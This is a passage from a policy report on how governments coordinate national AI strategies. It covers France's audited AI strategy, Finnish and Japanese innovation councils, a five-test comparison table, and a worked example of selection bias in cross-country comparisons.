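| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, except doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research received a third more money than planned, while teaching below doctoral level received nothing. The economic part received less than a third of its planned funding, even though the coordinator worked in the directorate that led that part. The armed forces ministry ran the defence part separately, so more than a quarter of the money was largely outside the common strategy.

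These figures are approximate because the administrations in charge had great difficulty reconstructing what they had spent. Without such information, a coordinator can hardly persuade a ministry to change its spending.

The auditors had already found in April 2023 that steering of the strategy had weakened because officials had gradually stopped collecting indicators of progress. They recommended a shared set of objectives and indicators, which the government adopted only in 2024. The government also launched the strategy's second phase without evaluating the first as a whole.

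France 2030, the prime minister's investment programme, funded the second phase, which made spending easier to follow. The coordinator chaired the committees that prepared projects but didn't control the money; the General Secretariat for Investment signed the decisions. Anything above €15 million also needed the approval of a committee of senior officials and the prime minister, which took several months.

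Spending was slow. The government had announced €1.5 billion for this phase and later reduced it to just under €1.1 billion. By the end of June 2025, it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. It made its first financial commitments to the largest project, a group of university AI centres, three years after announcing the project.

#### What worked

The auditors credited the strategy with building up research centres and with the Jean Zay supercomputer, which academics and companies can use free or at low cost. The number of French AI start-ups had doubled since 2021, to more than 1,000. The auditors were much less impressed with the use of AI in public services and with training for people outside the field. About a third of the recommendations in the 2018 report that inspired the strategy were still largely undone in 2025.

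Research had an advantage because the national computing institute, Inria, coordinated that part of the strategy, knew the researchers and had a strong interest in their success. Training schoolteachers or changing how tax offices work required ministries to change their usual work for a strategy that wasn't their own. Korea's early results look similar, with faster progress where one body leads the work and benefits from it.

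Some coordination between strategies also succeeded. Officials working on the AI and electronics strategies designed a joint competition for AI that runs inside devices such as cars. But the same directorate ran both strategies, so this is weak evidence that the coordinator could bring separate ministries together.

France set up a Health Data Hub in 2019 to give researchers secure access to medical records. The public health code sets out the hub's tasks, and it opened early on a limited scale during the pandemic. The French privacy regulator then objected to its choice of Microsoft to host the data. A specialised body like this can build the platform that a hospital project needs, but it still has to deal with whoever is responsible for privacy.

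#### A stronger centre, on paper

The auditors wanted the government to replace the coordinator with a secretariat under the prime minister by the end of 2025. It would have authority over the other bodies, a budget covering several ministries and a proper team. Of the five tests, these demands address legal force, money and staff.

Three government inspectorates that examined AI in the public administration found in July 2026 that each administration was still innovating within its own means, without coordination or real sharing (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026). In most cases its digital department was running the work, and senior managers weren't treating AI as part of a wider plan for the service. The inspectorates' subject was narrower than the national strategy, but a stronger centre was supposed to solve this kind of problem.

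### Older councils for science and innovation

AI committees are new, but governments have had central councils for research and innovation for decades. In 2015, the year Sweden's prime minister set up a national innovation council, Sylvia Schwaag Serger, Emily Wise and Erik Arnold reviewed experience with such councils for the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Researchers in this field commonly distinguish councils by what the government wants from them:

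- A planning council works almost like an extra ministry, and its members design policy together.
- A coordinating council tries to align the ministries' policies, but its conclusions don't always bind them.
- An advisory council only gives opinions.

Korea's AI committee has the ambitions of a planning council and, for most purposes, the powers of a coordinating one.

Finland's council was the model other countries studied most often. The prime minister chaired it, and several ministers attended along with people from universities and industry. The prime minister's presence gave ministers a reason to read the papers and attend in person instead of sending a substitute. Ministers and outside experts could also regularly debate long-term policy there before the annual budget limited their choices.

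The government that took office in 2015 made the council smaller and cut public spending on research. The OECD's 2017 review of Finnish innovation policy found that the council had lost much of its earlier influence, although the prime minister still chaired it. The chair's rank can't explain the decline because it hadn't changed. The prime minister's interest in the subject is a better explanation, and any committee that relies on its chair could lose influence in the same way.

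The secretariat matters because a prime minister can spend only a few hours on innovation policy every few months, so somebody else has to find the disagreements, prepare options and check afterwards what happened. Independent analysts can do this without favouring one ministry, but they can lose touch with the ministries that have to carry out the decisions, so using seconded officials can be reasonable.

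Japan's science council is better equipped than most such bodies. The prime minister chairs it, the Cabinet Office provides its secretariat, and since 2014 it has directed a research programme that spans ministries. The council chooses the programme's subjects and directors and allocates the money. Ministries that want to take part have to work with others, which gives the council some influence over them even though it cannot punish them.

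This research consists mostly of case studies and interviews, which are good for explaining how a council works but much weaker for measuring its effect. Interviewees may overrate a council because they sit on it, or underrate it because their ministry lost an argument there. A 2018 OECD comparison of research policy in 35 countries found councils of this kind in most of them, so there are few similar countries without one to compare against.

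### How do these bodies do on the five tests?

| Body or arrangement | Legal force | Money | Staff | Recorded win over an objector | Change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duties studied in 2022 | Binding, but with no clear penalty | Through the budget office | Too few experts, the researchers believe | None; some agencies complied after publicity | Two orders outlasted Trump's first term |
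| EU expert group | None over member states | None | Relies on the Commission | None reported | Not tested in the audit |
| French coordinator | None over other ministries | Prepares decisions that others sign | Mainly one deputy | None reported | The post survived several governments |
| Finland's council | Coordinates and advises | No budget for ministries' programmes | A small secretariat | Hard to establish | Survived, but lost influence |

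The American case is the most useful warning about the first test. Agencies had a legal duty, but many produced nothing that outsiders could find. Korea's ministries are in much the same position when they respond to the committee's recommendations.

The EU's enforcement problems apply less readily to Korea, because a Korean president can dismiss a health minister, while the Commission has no such power over a German one. The EU's monitoring problems are much more relevant, because they came from vague targets and a coordinator that stopped checking progress, and a president's authority doesn't help if nobody reports that a ministry is late.

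Korea is ahead of the EU and France on paper because most of its recommendations name a ministry and a date. An outside researcher could apply the Stanford method to them almost unchanged, but would probably have to rate many as "unknown" because a ministry can meet them with an internal document.

Korea's committee also has far more people than the French coordinator. The French experience is still relevant, because the coordinator had two other problems that a larger staff wouldn't have fixed. Other bodies held the money, and a powerful ministry could run its own part of the strategy.

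Innovation councils probably had an easier task than AI committees. They dealt largely with research, where a ministry that cooperates can hope for a bigger budget. An AI committee also asks ministries to loosen rules, share data and accept a common system. A health ministry, for example, gains little from giving a company access to chest scans, and it will get the blame if a patient's record leaks. But presidents and prime ministers currently care more about AI than they usually do about research policy, so an AI committee may get more of their time.

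### Would it have happened anyway?

Governments that care about AI are more likely to set up a committee, and also more likely to spend money on AI, hire experts and push ministries to act. A study that compares countries with and without a committee will therefore tend to overstate the committee's effect, because the government's interest would have produced some of the same results anyway.

Suppose there are 20 countries. Ten governments are keen on AI and raise their spending on it by 40%, whether or not they have a committee. The other ten raise it by 10%. Eight of the keen governments set up a committee, but only two of the others do.

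| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Keen governments, spending up 40% | 8 | 2 |
| Other governments, spending up 10% | 2 | 8 |
| Average increase | 34% | 16% |

The countries with a committee average $(8 \times 40 + 2 \times 10)/10 = 34\%$, and the rest average $(2 \times 40 + 8 \times 10)/10 = 16\%$. The committees appear to add 18 percentage points, although in this example they have no effect.

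Comparing only the keen governments with one another would remove the error, since all ten raised their spending by 40%. But nobody can measure with much confidence how keen a government is, because its speeches are poor evidence and its spending is part of what the study is meant to explain.

In the real cases, too, it is hard to tell how much a strategy or council caused. France rose from thirteenth to fifth place in one international AI ranking between September 2024 and September 2025, and the auditors list this among the strategy's early results. The strategy may have helped, but private investors and French researchers' existing strength in mathematics also did. In Finland, a government with other priorities both weakened the council and cut research spending, so the weaker council didn't necessarily cause the cuts.

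Comparisons between countries can also understate a coordinator's effect. A government may create a coordinator because its ministries are unusually bad at working together, and comparing it with countries whose ministries cooperate better would then make the coordinator look useless. Openness creates a similar bias, because auditors find very little to criticise in a government that publishes nothing. The American agencies looked bad partly because the law required them to publish so much.

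Studies within one country avoid some of these difficulties, because every ministry has the same president and the same general interest in AI. The Korean health ministry, for example, has 17 recommendations in the master plan and presumably many other digital projects outside it. If it finished the 17 much sooner than comparable projects outside the plan, that would be some evidence that the plan matters. But a ministry that helped to write the plan may have put its easiest projects in it, which could skew the comparison.

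The best evidence would be a record of what each ministry intended before the committee took up a dispute. The committee could ask each ministry for a short statement of its plans at the start and publish it after the vote. If the health ministry had written in January that it would keep its consent rules, then changed them in June after losing the vote, outsiders would have a reason to credit the committee. They would still have to check whether a court ruling or scandal between those dates had caused the change.
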